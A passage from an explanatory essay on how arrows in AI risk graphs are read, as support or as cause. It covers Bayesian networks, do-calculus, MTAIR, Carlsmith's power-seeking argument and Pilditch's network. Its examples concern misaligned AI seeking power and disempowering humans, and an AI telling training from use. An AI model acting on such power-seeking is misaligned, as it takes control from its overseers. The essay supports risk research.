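# Belief networks and causal models in AI risk analysis: what the arrows mean

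## What an arrow in a risk graph can mean

A risk graph is a diagram of boxes and arrows that analysts use to reason about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Each box holds a claim or an event, such as "developers deploy a misaligned system" (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) or "humans lose control of major institutions", and the arrows join the boxes into paths that end at the catastrophe. Many risk graphs also include probabilities, with the probability of the last box calculated from those of the earlier ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies five research traditions behind the practice. Nuclear and aerospace engineering contributed the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of events that would produce it, and computer science contributed the Bayesian network. Risk graphs also draw on the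 argument map, which lays out the reasons for and against a claim. An arrow means different things in these traditions. In a fault tree, the links connect component failures to the accident they cause, while in an argument map, an arrow runs from a reason to the claim it supports.

The difference matters when someone wants to act on the graph. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on turning written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks, reproduces forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2024 for the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts in that study put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17%. They raised it to 31.6% if an AI system causes an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, which the study treats as a warning shot, and lowered it to 14.3% if no such event occurs. It is natural to draw this as an arrow from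 "warning shot" to "extinction". But the percentages fit two explanations equally well, and the explanations have different implications for a government that could prevent warning shots. If a warning shot is itself a step towards extinction, preventing it might bring the risk down to 14.3%. If the experts raised their figure because a warning shot would reveal that AI systems are more dangerous than they had thought, preventing it would leave the danger unchanged.

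### Credences and a small example

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, treats probabilities as credences in the chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* of his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009). The conditional probability P(A | B) is then the credence in A assuming B is certain. A and B are independent if P(A | B) equals P(A), meaning that learning B does not change the credence in A. They are conditionally independent given a third claim K if learning B does not change the credence in A once K is known.

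Bayes's rule connects the two directions of a conditional probability:

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e)

Pearl's example in *Causality* is someone woken at night by a burglar alarm. She thinks an attempted burglary would trigger the alarm with probability 0.95, that something else would trigger it with probability 0.01, and that one house in ten thousand suffers an attempt on any given night. Hearing the alarm should raise her credence in an attempted burglary almost a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. She is inferring a possible cause from its effect, and Bayes's rule applies equally well in either direction.

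A second example, about AI, has only three claims. A developer tests a system before deployment. Let M be the claim that the system is misaligned, W the claim that warning signs appear in testing, and C the claim that a catastrophe follows. Suppose an analyst holds the following credences, which estimate nothing and merely keep the arithmetic easy:

- P(M) = 0.2
- P(W | M) = 0.6 and P(W | not M) = 0.1
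- P(C | M) = 0.3 and P(C | not M) = 0.01

Warning signs can appear with or without misalignment, so their overall probability is a weighted sum, and Bayes's rule then gives the credence in misalignment after each test result:

P(W) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20

P(M | W) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

P(M | no W) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10

The overall probability of catastrophe is another weighted sum:

P(C) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.068

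To find how the test bears on catastrophe the analyst needs one more assumption, namely that W has no further bearing on C once M is settled. This is a substantive assumption. It excludes, for example, a developer who sees the warning signs and keeps the system off the market. Granting it,

P(C | W) = 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.184

P(C | no W) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.039

Warning signs therefore take the credence in catastrophe from 6.8% to 18.4%, and a clean test takes it down to 3.9%.

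### From argument map to Bayesian network

One way to draw the analyst's reasoning is as an argument map, which needs no numbers. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes such a map as a record of the core claims in a text, which claims support or challenge others, and the assumptions and doubts that go with them. Here the map would be W → M → C, because warning signs are a reason to think the system is misaligned, and misalignment is a reason to expect a catastrophe. Both arrows show support and run from evidence or a reason to the claim it supports.

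A Bayesian network does need them. Its purpose is to represent a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the claims being true or false. Three claims have eight combinations and twenty claims have more than a million, so nobody writes the whole list out for a graph of any size. The way round this, as *Causality* sets it out, begins by putting the variables in some order. Whatever the order, the joint probability equals a product in which each variable appears once, conditional on everything before it. Often a variable depends on only a few of its predecessors, and the rest make no difference once those few are known. The modeller keeps a smallest sufficient set of predecessors, calls them the variable's parents, and draws an arrow from each parent to the variable. The joint distribution is then

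P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A Bayesian network is a graph of this sort, with no cycles, together with a probability table for each node given its parents. The three-claim example needs five numbers instead of the seven needed for an unrestricted joint distribution.

The modeller chooses the order of the variables in this construction, and that order decides which way the arrows point. The forum post *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* describes someone who applies the procedure to a garden with rain, a sprinkler, wet ground and slippery ground, considering "wet" first and "rain" last. That order rules out an arrow from rain to wet, whatever the data. *Causality* notes that the set of parents is sure to be unique only if every combination of values has some positive probability. This condition fails where one claim is true by definition whenever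 another is. It may well fail in a risk graph with separate boxes for "humans lose control" and "an existential catastrophe occurs", if losing control is part of what the second box means.

The term "belief network" is used loosely. Pearl's *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) used it for a graph whose nodes are propositions or variables, whose arcs are direct dependencies, and whose conditional probabilities measure the strength of those dependencies. Textbooks still use the term for any Bayesian network, as Poole and Mackworth's does in its section *Probabilistic Causal Models*. For risk graphs, it is more useful to reserve the term for Bayesian networks whose arrows mean only that learning one claim changes the credence in another.

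Much of the information in a Bayesian network lies in the arrows it lacks, since each missing arrow is an independence assumption. The rule for reading these assumptions off the graph is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). Pearl's standard illustration has five variables. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Any path between two nodes consists of three kinds of junction:

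- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are dependent, and learning B makes them independent. Once someone knows that the pavement is wet, hearing that it rained adds nothing about slipperiness.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Rain and sprinkler are correlated through the season, and independent within any one season.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the pattern reverses. The ends are independent until someone learns B or one of its effects. Given a wet pavement, finding out that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

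Two sets of variables are d-separated by a third if the third blocks every path between them. They are then independent, given the third, in every distribution that fits the graph. *Causality* reports that sets that are not d-separated are dependent, given the third, in almost all such distributions, because only precisely tuned parameters could make them independent.

It is easy to condition on a collider without noticing. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students for high grades or musical talent. Among its students, the two traits are negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent. Admission is the collider, and looking only at admitted students conditions on it.

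In the AI example, the only path between W and C goes through M. Learning M blocks that path, so W and C are independent given M. This is the extra assumption the analyst made to get from warning signs to catastrophe. A second warning sign that depended only on M would also be independent of the first given M.

### Two graphs, one distribution

The analyst could have drawn the example differently. Misalignment is presumably a common cause of the warning signs and the catastrophe, so a causal graph would be W ← M → C. This graph requires the tables P(M), P(W | M) and P(C | M), which are the numbers listed at the start. The support graph W → M → C requires P(W), P(M | W) and P(C | M), and the calculation above gives the first two. Multiplying each graph's tables gives the following.

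| Misaligned | Warning signs | Catastrophe | Causal graph: P(M) × P(W given M) × P(C given M) | Support graph: P(W) × P(M given W) × P(C given M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0360 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0360 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0840 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0840 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0240 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0240 |
| yes | no | no | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0560 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0560 |
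| no | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0008 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0008 |
| no | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0792 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.0792 |
| no | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0072 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0072 |
| no | no | no | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.7128 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.7128 |

The agreement holds for any numbers. Both P(M) × P(W | M) and P(W) × P(M | W) equal the joint probability of M and W, so one can replace the other, and the remaining factor is the same in both graphs. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) makes this argument for three variables and then states the general result that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders. An uncoupled collider is a node where arrows from two unlinked nodes meet. This kind of equivalence is usually called Markov equivalence.

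By the same theorem, the graph C → M → W is also equivalent. Its first table would hold P(C) = 0.068, and its second would hold P(M | C) ≈ 0.88 and P(M | no C) ≈ 0.15. This graph starts with the catastrophe and ends with the test result, yet it reproduces every credence. The collider W → M ← C is not equivalent, because it implies that warning signs and catastrophe are independent when M is unknown. In the example they are dependent, since the probability of catastrophe is 18.4% with warning signs and 3.9% without them.

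Calculating credences therefore cannot distinguish the support graph from the causal graph. Both give P(C | W) = 0.184. A larger sample of tested systems would not help, because it would only improve the estimate of a distribution that both graphs share. The graphs differ only in what they predict when someone sets W or M from outside. Verma and Pearl overstate this when they describe equivalent models as ones that no experiment could distinguish, since their formal definition concerns only probability distributions. Ten years later, *Causality* states more carefully that equivalent networks are indistinguishable without "manipulative experimentation or temporal information".

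Not every arrow can be reversed. In the sprinkler network, one can reverse the arrow from season to rain and keep the same distribution, but reversing the arrow from rain to wet pavement would remove a collider and, with it, an independence that data could confirm or refute. Probabilities therefore constrain the direction of some arrows, but they constrain none in W → M → C, because it has no collider. The same is true of a chain of premises leading to a catastrophe, which is a common form of AI risk argument.

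### Dawid's warning

The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to reading causes into graphs of this kind. In *Beware of the DAG!* (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the kind that underlies a Bayesian network), Dawid (2010) critically examined attempts to extract causal conclusions from independencies in purely observational data. He found that these attempts needed more explicit justification than they usually got, and he asked for a clean separation between formal causal language and intuitive causal assumptions. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) restates the objection using Markov equivalence. Conditional independence is symmetric, so arrows are an odd way to represent it. He compares them to the contour lines on a map, which help the reader but correspond to nothing visible on the ground. For Dawid, it is reification, or mistaking the map for the territory, to treat the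 arrow A → B as a causal influence of A on B merely because it appears in a probabilistic graph.

Dawid accepts that graphs can carry causal meaning, but only with "a fresh start, with new semantics" and assumptions that link causes to probabilities. A common one is the causal Markov assumption, under which a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. Dawid doubts that such assumptions should be accepted as routinely as they are. A reader who thinks him too severe on that can still accept his narrower point about arrows, which depends only on the theorem.

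Pearl's own work moved from a probabilistic to a causal interpretation of graphs, the change that Dawid insists on marking. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988), which gave belief networks their standard treatment, has sections on the role of causality and on the distinction between causal and evidential support. But its formal account of graphs is about information. The chapter *Markov and Bayesian Networks* presents its axioms for "X is independent of Y, given Z" as a definition of informational dependency. In the *Preface to the Fourth Printing*, Pearl describes the transition to the causal interpretation as a major development that the book could not include. He later admitted in a footnote to *Causality* (2000) that he had been as guilty as his colleagues in statistics of putting conditional independence at the centre.

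Writers on AI risk often don't make this distinction. Jackson and colleagues list as an advantage of Bayesian networks that they "make causal structure explicit". That is true when a network's author drew the arrows from cause to effect and meant them causally, but the formalism does not supply the causal structure. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* goes further and, after treating probability as rational credence, describes the factorisation into nodes and parents as embodying causal assumptions. The table above is a counterexample, because the same distribution also factorises along arrows from the warning signs to the misalignment.

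### What a causal model adds

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a section he wrote for Stuart Russell's AI textbook, gives a two-variable example. Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire represent the same joint distribution, but most people resist treating them as equivalent because they know that clearing the smoke would not put out the fire. To capture that knowledge, the modeller has to ask which variable responds to the other, rather than whether the two are dependent. An arrow drawn this way is a causal arrow, running from cause to effect, and a network of such arrows is a causal model. It predicts what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, as well as what one should believe after observing it.

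Pearl writes such a change as do(X = x). To compute its effect one deletes from the product the factor for the variable that someone has set, puts in the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the other factors, and keeps those factors as they were. In the sprinkler network the full product has five factors. Turning the sprinkler on removes P(sprinkler | season) and leaves

P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on) × P(slippery | wet)

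The deletion removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but a gardener who has just switched the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from doing so.

The recipe assumes that the other factors do not change. Pearl justifies this in *Causality* by arguing that each child and its parents together represent a stable mechanism, and that we can alter one mechanism without disturbing the rest. This assumption, called invariance, is not contained in a joint distribution. Pearl states that even a completely specified joint distribution does not determine the effects of interventions.

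Dawid prefers to show the same commitment in the graph. He adds a node F with an arrow into the variable A that someone might set. F records whether A was set by outside intervention or got its value in the ordinary course of things. With F, the chain F → A → B → C and the fork F → A ← B → C are no longer equivalent. The fork now has a collider at A, which implies that setting A changes neither B nor C, whereas the chain allows both to change. F adds causal meaning only for the variable it points at, so the direction of the arrow between B and C in the fork still has no causal meaning. A risk graph would need such a node for every box that a policy might act on.

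### The do-calculus and its starting point

Deleting a factor is enough when every table in the causal network is available, but often a table is missing because some variables have not been measured. Pearl introduced the do-calculus for such cases in 1995, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states its three rules compactly. Each rule permits a change to an expression containing "do" if a certain d-separation holds in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. The first rule allows one to add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome under the intervention. The second allows one to exchange an action for an observation when setting the variable to a value would have the same bearing on the outcome as seeing it take that value. The third allows one to add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do", the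 resulting formula can be estimated from observational data.

Suppose someone wants the effect of the sprinkler on slipperiness from records of past days. The raw correlation misleads, because days with the sprinkler on tend to be dry days in dry seasons. Averaging over the seasons corrects for this. If the records do not mention the season, Pearl shows that averaging over rain does as well:

P(slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(slippery | sprinkler = on, rain) × P(rain) + P(slippery | sprinkler = on, no rain) × P(no rain)

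Every term on the right is an observed frequency. The graph justifies using them because, in it, rain blocks the only non-causal path between sprinkler and slipperiness.

Researchers proved in 2006 that the rules of do-calculus are complete for causal effects, meaning that if they cannot remove the "do", the graph and the observational data do not determine the answer. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) defines completeness separately for each problem and finds that the rules are incomplete for a more general question about which effects one can compute from the available distributions.

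Pearl states the three rules of the do-calculus for distributions compatible with a given causal diagram, and the rules don't test whether that diagram is right. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* credits the do-calculus with turning Bayesian networks into laboratories for counterfactual exploration, but the do-calculus can't do this for a network of support arrows. If someone enters such a network into software and applies do() to a node, the software will return a definite number, computed as if each reason were a cause. Even a causal Bayesian network is not enough for counterfactuals in the strict sense, such as whether a particular catastrophe would have happened had the developer acted otherwise. According to *Causality*, these require equations that determine each variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors.

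## The case for graphs of belief

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so much of the reasoning about one draws on analogies, track records and expert opinion. Such evidence can make a catastrophe more or less credible but cannot cause one, which is the main reason to build a risk graph out of support arrows. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published its work in 2021 and 2022, deliberately built its graph this way, and its team wrote that the model "is not a causal model per se".

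### From a map of disputes to a model

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019 with *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Many of its boxes hold questions that divide AI safety researchers. One is whether contemporary machine learning will scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. Another is whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent. Cottier and Shah describe the arrows between boxes as "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". They wanted the diagram to help people find where they disagreed, so they left out premises that researchers already shared.

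This definition is loose. When a reader asked why one arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being economically outcompeted, the reply was that, months later, nobody could be certain of the original reason. According to the same reply, another possible arrow was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow here may therefore mean only that it was left out to limit clutter, whereas in a Bayesian network it is an independence assumption.

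*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) describes a plan to map the disputed hypotheses first and then convert the map into software that could hold probability estimates and calculate with them. The team used Analytica, a commercial program in which users build quantitative models as diagrams. Ovals and rounded rectangles represent hypotheses and other uncertain quantities. Boxes with a bold outline are modules, which open into smaller graphs, and small squares represent AND, OR and NOT.

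The top level has modules on hardware, neuroscience, AI progress and competition between developers, as well as one on analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. These feed into modules about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that humans do. The main outputs are two kinds of failure, one in which a misaligned HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and one in which humans gradually lose control. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability estimate for the second. The team accepts that some arrows also represent causal relationships, but includes these only because they help estimate probabilities.

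The graph has no cycles, but the team did not build a full Bayesian network. In such a network, a claim with five true-or-false parents needs 32 conditional probabilities, and getting that many from experts takes a lot of work. Analytica lets the modeller link nodes by formulas instead, but it calculates only in the direction of the arrows. Someone who learned that HLMI had arrived early could use a Bayesian network to work out what that implied about hardware, but could not use MTAIR to do so.

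### Why an analogy can only be support

The module on analogies concerns how hard it is to make an intelligent system slightly more intelligent. If improvements remain easy around the human level, AI might go from HLMI to something far more capable very quickly. The evidence comes from human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the longer history of AI. For example, if our ancestors' intelligence rose fast without a large increase in selection pressure, evolution presumably did not have to solve ever harder problems, and perhaps AI developers will not have to either. If the neocortex has the same architecture throughout, that would suggest that a simple algorithm underlies general intelligence.

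These are not causes, since a uniform neocortex does not make a neural network easier to improve, and governments cannot change how our ancestors evolved in order to slow AI down. A graph with only causal arrows would have to leave such arguments out, even though people on both sides of the debate rely on them.

MTAIR handles them with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others once the hypothesis is settled:

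P(easy | e₁, …, eₙ) is proportional to P(easy) × P(e₁ | easy) × … × P(eₙ | easy)

Take the neocortex alone, with invented numbers. Let the prior credence in easy improvements be 0.5, and let a uniform neocortex have probability 0.6 if improvements are easy and 0.3 if they are hard. Then

P(easy | uniform) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

P(easy | not uniform) = 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36

If anatomical research raises the credence in uniformity to 0.8, and has no other bearing on the question, the credence in easy improvements becomes 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.61. The team chose this method because claims about brains and evolution are often much more certain than their relevance to AI, and the method treats those two uncertainties separately. In the diagram, the claim about the neocortex feeds into the node for easy improvements, while the classifier's probabilities are conditional in the opposite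 direction, and a graph of belief can consistently include both.

Another part of MTAIR goes from an effect back to its cause. It is a possible adjustment against very early dates for HLMI, on the grounds that AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close. The lack of disruption is evidence about how near HLMI is, but it doesn't delay HLMI.

### Jaynes's urn and Howard's relevance diagrams

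The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended this use of probability in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). One of his examples is drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Suppose the urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone puts the first ball in her pocket without looking, then draws a second and sees that it is red. Her credence that the first ball was red should fall from 1/2 to 4/9, because the ball in her pocket must be one of the other nine, and four of those are red. If the urn had held only one red ball, drawing it second would make her certain that the first was white.

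The first draw physically affects the second, because taking out a red ball leaves fewer for the next draw, but the second cannot affect the first. Yet the conditional probability is 4/9 in both directions. Jaynes concluded that conditional probabilities express logical dependence, meaning what we can infer about one proposition from another, and that physical dependence is a separate matter. On his view, MTAIR's arrow from the neocortex to AI progress is as legitimate as an inference from the second ball to the first.

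Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, reached a similar position through practical work. Around 1980 he and James Matheson developed the influence diagram, which adds nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes to a network of uncertain quantities. Howard later called the part containing only uncertainties a relevance diagram, because "influence" sounded causal. An arrow in a relevance diagram means the same as one in MTAIR, and Bayes's rule can reverse it if the two nodes otherwise depend on the same information. Reversing an arrow is useful when an expert knows one direction better than the other. For example, a doctor may have a good idea of how often a disease produces a symptom, while the patient wants to know the probability of the disease given the symptom.

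### Carlsmith's six premises

Experts on AI can supply conditional credences in the same way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the best-known argument of this form. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the strategic value of gaining power. Carlsmith gives each premise a credence on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

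| By 2070 | Credence given the earlier premises | Credence in all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
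| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The multiplication uses the chain rule, the same product that a Bayesian network starts from:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

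Carlsmith's premises, like the variables in a Bayesian network, can be put in any order. He could have started with the existential catastrophe and worked back to the feasibility of APS systems, and coherent credences would have given the same overall probability. His order roughly follows the order of events, which makes the credences easier to think about, but the calculation works whether or not each premise causes the next.

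The rule also lets a reader check whether someone's credences are consistent. In an appendix, Carlsmith drops the premise about incentives, and his credence in the third premise falls from 40% to 35%. He explains that a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives. Since he gives strong incentives a credence of 80%, the 35% must equal 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x, where x is his credence in the third premise if the incentives are weak. Solving for x gives an implied credence of 15%.

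The shorter version has three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which is slightly too low. Whenever all six premises of the long version hold, these three also hold, so the short version's probability should be at least the long version's 5.1%. The slip matters little, since Carlsmith rounds both figures to 5% and regards small differences as noise, but a reader can find it without knowing what causes what.

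Credences can be coherent and still badly wrong. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the product. The product is also a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

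### Adding the outside view

Carlsmith also had a doubt that none of his premises captures. His argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Martin, Chrisman and Englander included this doubt in a 2023 model for MTAIR, which they present in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They treat Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view", which breaks the question into steps, and contrast it with "outside views", which compare the question with a class of similar ones.

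The model is an influence diagram in Analytica with about 150 objects. In its upper half, users enter their own credences in the six premises or choose those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' figures imply a median risk of 9.15%, with enormous variation between reviewers. A few reviewers rejected the six-step breakdown entirely.

The lower left of the diagram holds the outside views. One is that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans. The others concern the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, the difficulty of forecasting without feedback, the tendency to overestimate new technologies, and the low prior probability that this century is the most important in history. Some of the arrows here are dashed. They mark considerations that should influence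 the user's thinking but aren't used in the calculation, so they are clearly not causal.

Users then decide how much weight each view deserves. If the inside view implies a risk of 5%, the outside view implies 1%, and the inside view gets three times the weight, the weighted average is 4%. Martin and his co-authors call their treatment of the outside view simplistic, and they doubt that anyone can merge the two kinds of view in a deep way. Averaging is a shortcut. For strict updating, users would have to judge how probable the record of failed predictions would be if the AI risk were real, and how probable it would be if the risk were not. Still, the model includes a reason for doubt that a graph of the steps to catastrophe would leave out.

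The model also lets users who are unsure of their credences replace each one with a spread of values. As the spreads widen, the median risk on Carlsmith's figures falls from 5% to about 0.75%. Martin and his co-authors show that this fall does not mean the risk is lower. The mean, which is what matters for a decision, hardly moves, because the model assumes that the factors vary independently, and the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. If the argument instead lists what must go right for humanity to survive, wider spreads make the catastrophe look more likely.

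### Pilditch's network

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, objected in 2022 that multiplying a chain of probabilities assumes a single path from cause to effect. This criticism would be fair if each claim depended only on the one before it, but Carlsmith conditions each premise on all the earlier ones, so the chain rule assumes nothing about causes. Pilditch's stronger objection is that a list of six numbers hides the other considerations behind each one. His alternative is a Bayesian network of eleven propositions, which borrows the categories of means, motive and opportunity from criminal trials. It gives a 1.68% probability that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

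It is not entirely clear what the arrows in Pilditch's network mean. He describes a Bayesian network as "an argument map with some maths underpinning it", which suggests that an arrow means one claim supports another. But in the caption to his results he says that the arrows run from cause to effect, and elsewhere he glosses "affect" as "cause". Several of the probability tables are closer to logical rules. The last node has five parents, so its table has 32 rows, and 30 of them contain a zero because he treats four of the parents as strictly necessary for the catastrophe.

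His calculations need only the belief reading. When he sets "an AGI has been built" to true, the risk by 2070 rises to 5.32%. That is the original 1.68% divided by the 31.55% probability that someone builds an AGI, which follows from the definition of conditional probability when the catastrophe cannot happen without one. The change also affects earlier variables in the graph. In his tables nobody can build an AGI without a viable design, so learning that one exists raises the credence in a viable design from 65% to certainty, whereas ordering someone to build one would not.

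Bayesian networks are best at this kind of updating, in every direction at once. Pilditch suggests asking which warning signs people would probably have seen beforehand if a catastrophe had occurred. A network can also stop its user from counting the same evidence twice. Pilditch quotes a story in which Abraham Lincoln receives a second report of some news and wants to know whether the two informants had worked separately. If both were repeating the same story, the second report added nothing. In a network, the shared source becomes a parent of both reports, and the calculation accounts for the overlap automatically.

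### Finding the disagreement

The best argument for graphs of belief may still be Cottier and Shah's original purpose, which was to map disagreements. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a forecasting tournament in which AI safety experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, agreed on many quantitative forecasts about AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. Martin and his co-authors suggest that the superforecasters had a more general distrust of arguments for AI catastrophe. If so, a graph of causal steps would show that the two groups' numbers differ, but not why. A graph of belief can show the reason because it can include a node for the reliability of such arguments.

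Breaking an argument into claims also lets researchers look for evidence on each claim separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, which is closely related but not identical. For instance, the review includes as a precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A researcher can look for evidence of that without taking a position on the whole argument.

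There is some sign that this works in practice. The comments below *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describe a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme. Several participants wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise into two claims, one about how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and one about how hard it is to build aligned ones. Participants also thought the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise was an unnatural stage in some of the takeovers they imagined, such as a silent coup, and they recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the inside view. These disagreements are specific, and some are about what the premises mean rather than how probable they are.

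Martin and his co-authors describe a more striking precedent, in which a model of what to do with disused oil platforms off the Californian coast helped 20 of 22 quarrelling organisations agree on a plan. But those organisations were choosing between known options for structures that already existed, so the case is little evidence that a model could help settle disputes over whether a technology will end in catastrophe.

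### The promise of decision support

MTAIR's team wanted to support decisions as well as clarify disagreements. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) offers a model for "exploration, planning, and/or decision support", and Martin and his co-authors want users to explore the consequences of different policies. The obvious objection is that this calls for a causal model. People do read MTAIR's graphs causally. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* calls the 2023 model's diagram, including its outside views, a "causal graph", and a commenter on that model defends it as a series of "causal steps".

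The best reply for MTAIR's defenders is that many decisions depend on facts that the decision will not change. In one of its own examples, the team asks how the payoff of an alignment strategy would change "if we believe hardware progress will accelerate". A graph of belief can answer this question because it is about learning something.

A funder might have to choose between two research programmes. The first is worth 10 units if AI abilities grow suddenly and 1 if they grow gradually, while the second is worth 2 and 5. With a credence of 0.3 in sudden growth, the first programme has an expected value of 3.7 and the second 4.1. At 0.4 the figures are 4.6 and 3.8, so the funder should switch to the first. Evidence about the neocortex alone could change the credence this much. No arrow in the graph has to be causal for this calculation. It also shows that the uncertainties worth further study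 are those that could move the credence past one third.

This reply works for much of what funders and researchers want from a risk graph. But it only moves the causal claims into the payoffs, since "worth 10 units if AI abilities grow suddenly" describes what the programme would achieve. The reply also holds only if funding a programme doesn't change the speed of AI progress. MTAIR has modules for safety research that are meant to show whether that research would make a misaligned HLMI less likely, and the result can guide decisions only if the arrow there is causal. The team allows for this by saying that some arrows are causal, but in the diagrams those arrows look the same as the arrow from the neocortex.

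## The case for graphs of cause and effect

One way to avoid confusing arrows that look alike but mean different things is to draw only causal ones, so that every box is a step towards some harm. Defenders of this approach accept that it leaves out evidence such as analogies and track records, because no safeguard works by changing that evidence.

Graphs of cause and effect help people find where to act. If a harm needs five steps in a row, stopping any one of them prevents it, so people can look for the step that is cheapest to stop. They can also compare safeguards that work in different places. Better network security makes attacks fail more often and a police operation leaves fewer attackers, but both reduce the number of successful attacks.

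AI companies usually add protections once a system reaches a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability is only the source of a risk, and that a company that measures nothing else cannot tell how far its protections have reduced the risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, set a limit on the risk itself. They require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

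A causal graph also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. A 5% credence in a catastrophe by 2070 is hard to contradict with anything that happens this year. But if a model implies that AI has multiplied the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and yearly damage barely changes, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model, and its builders would have to revisit their estimates.

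### Fault trees and event trees

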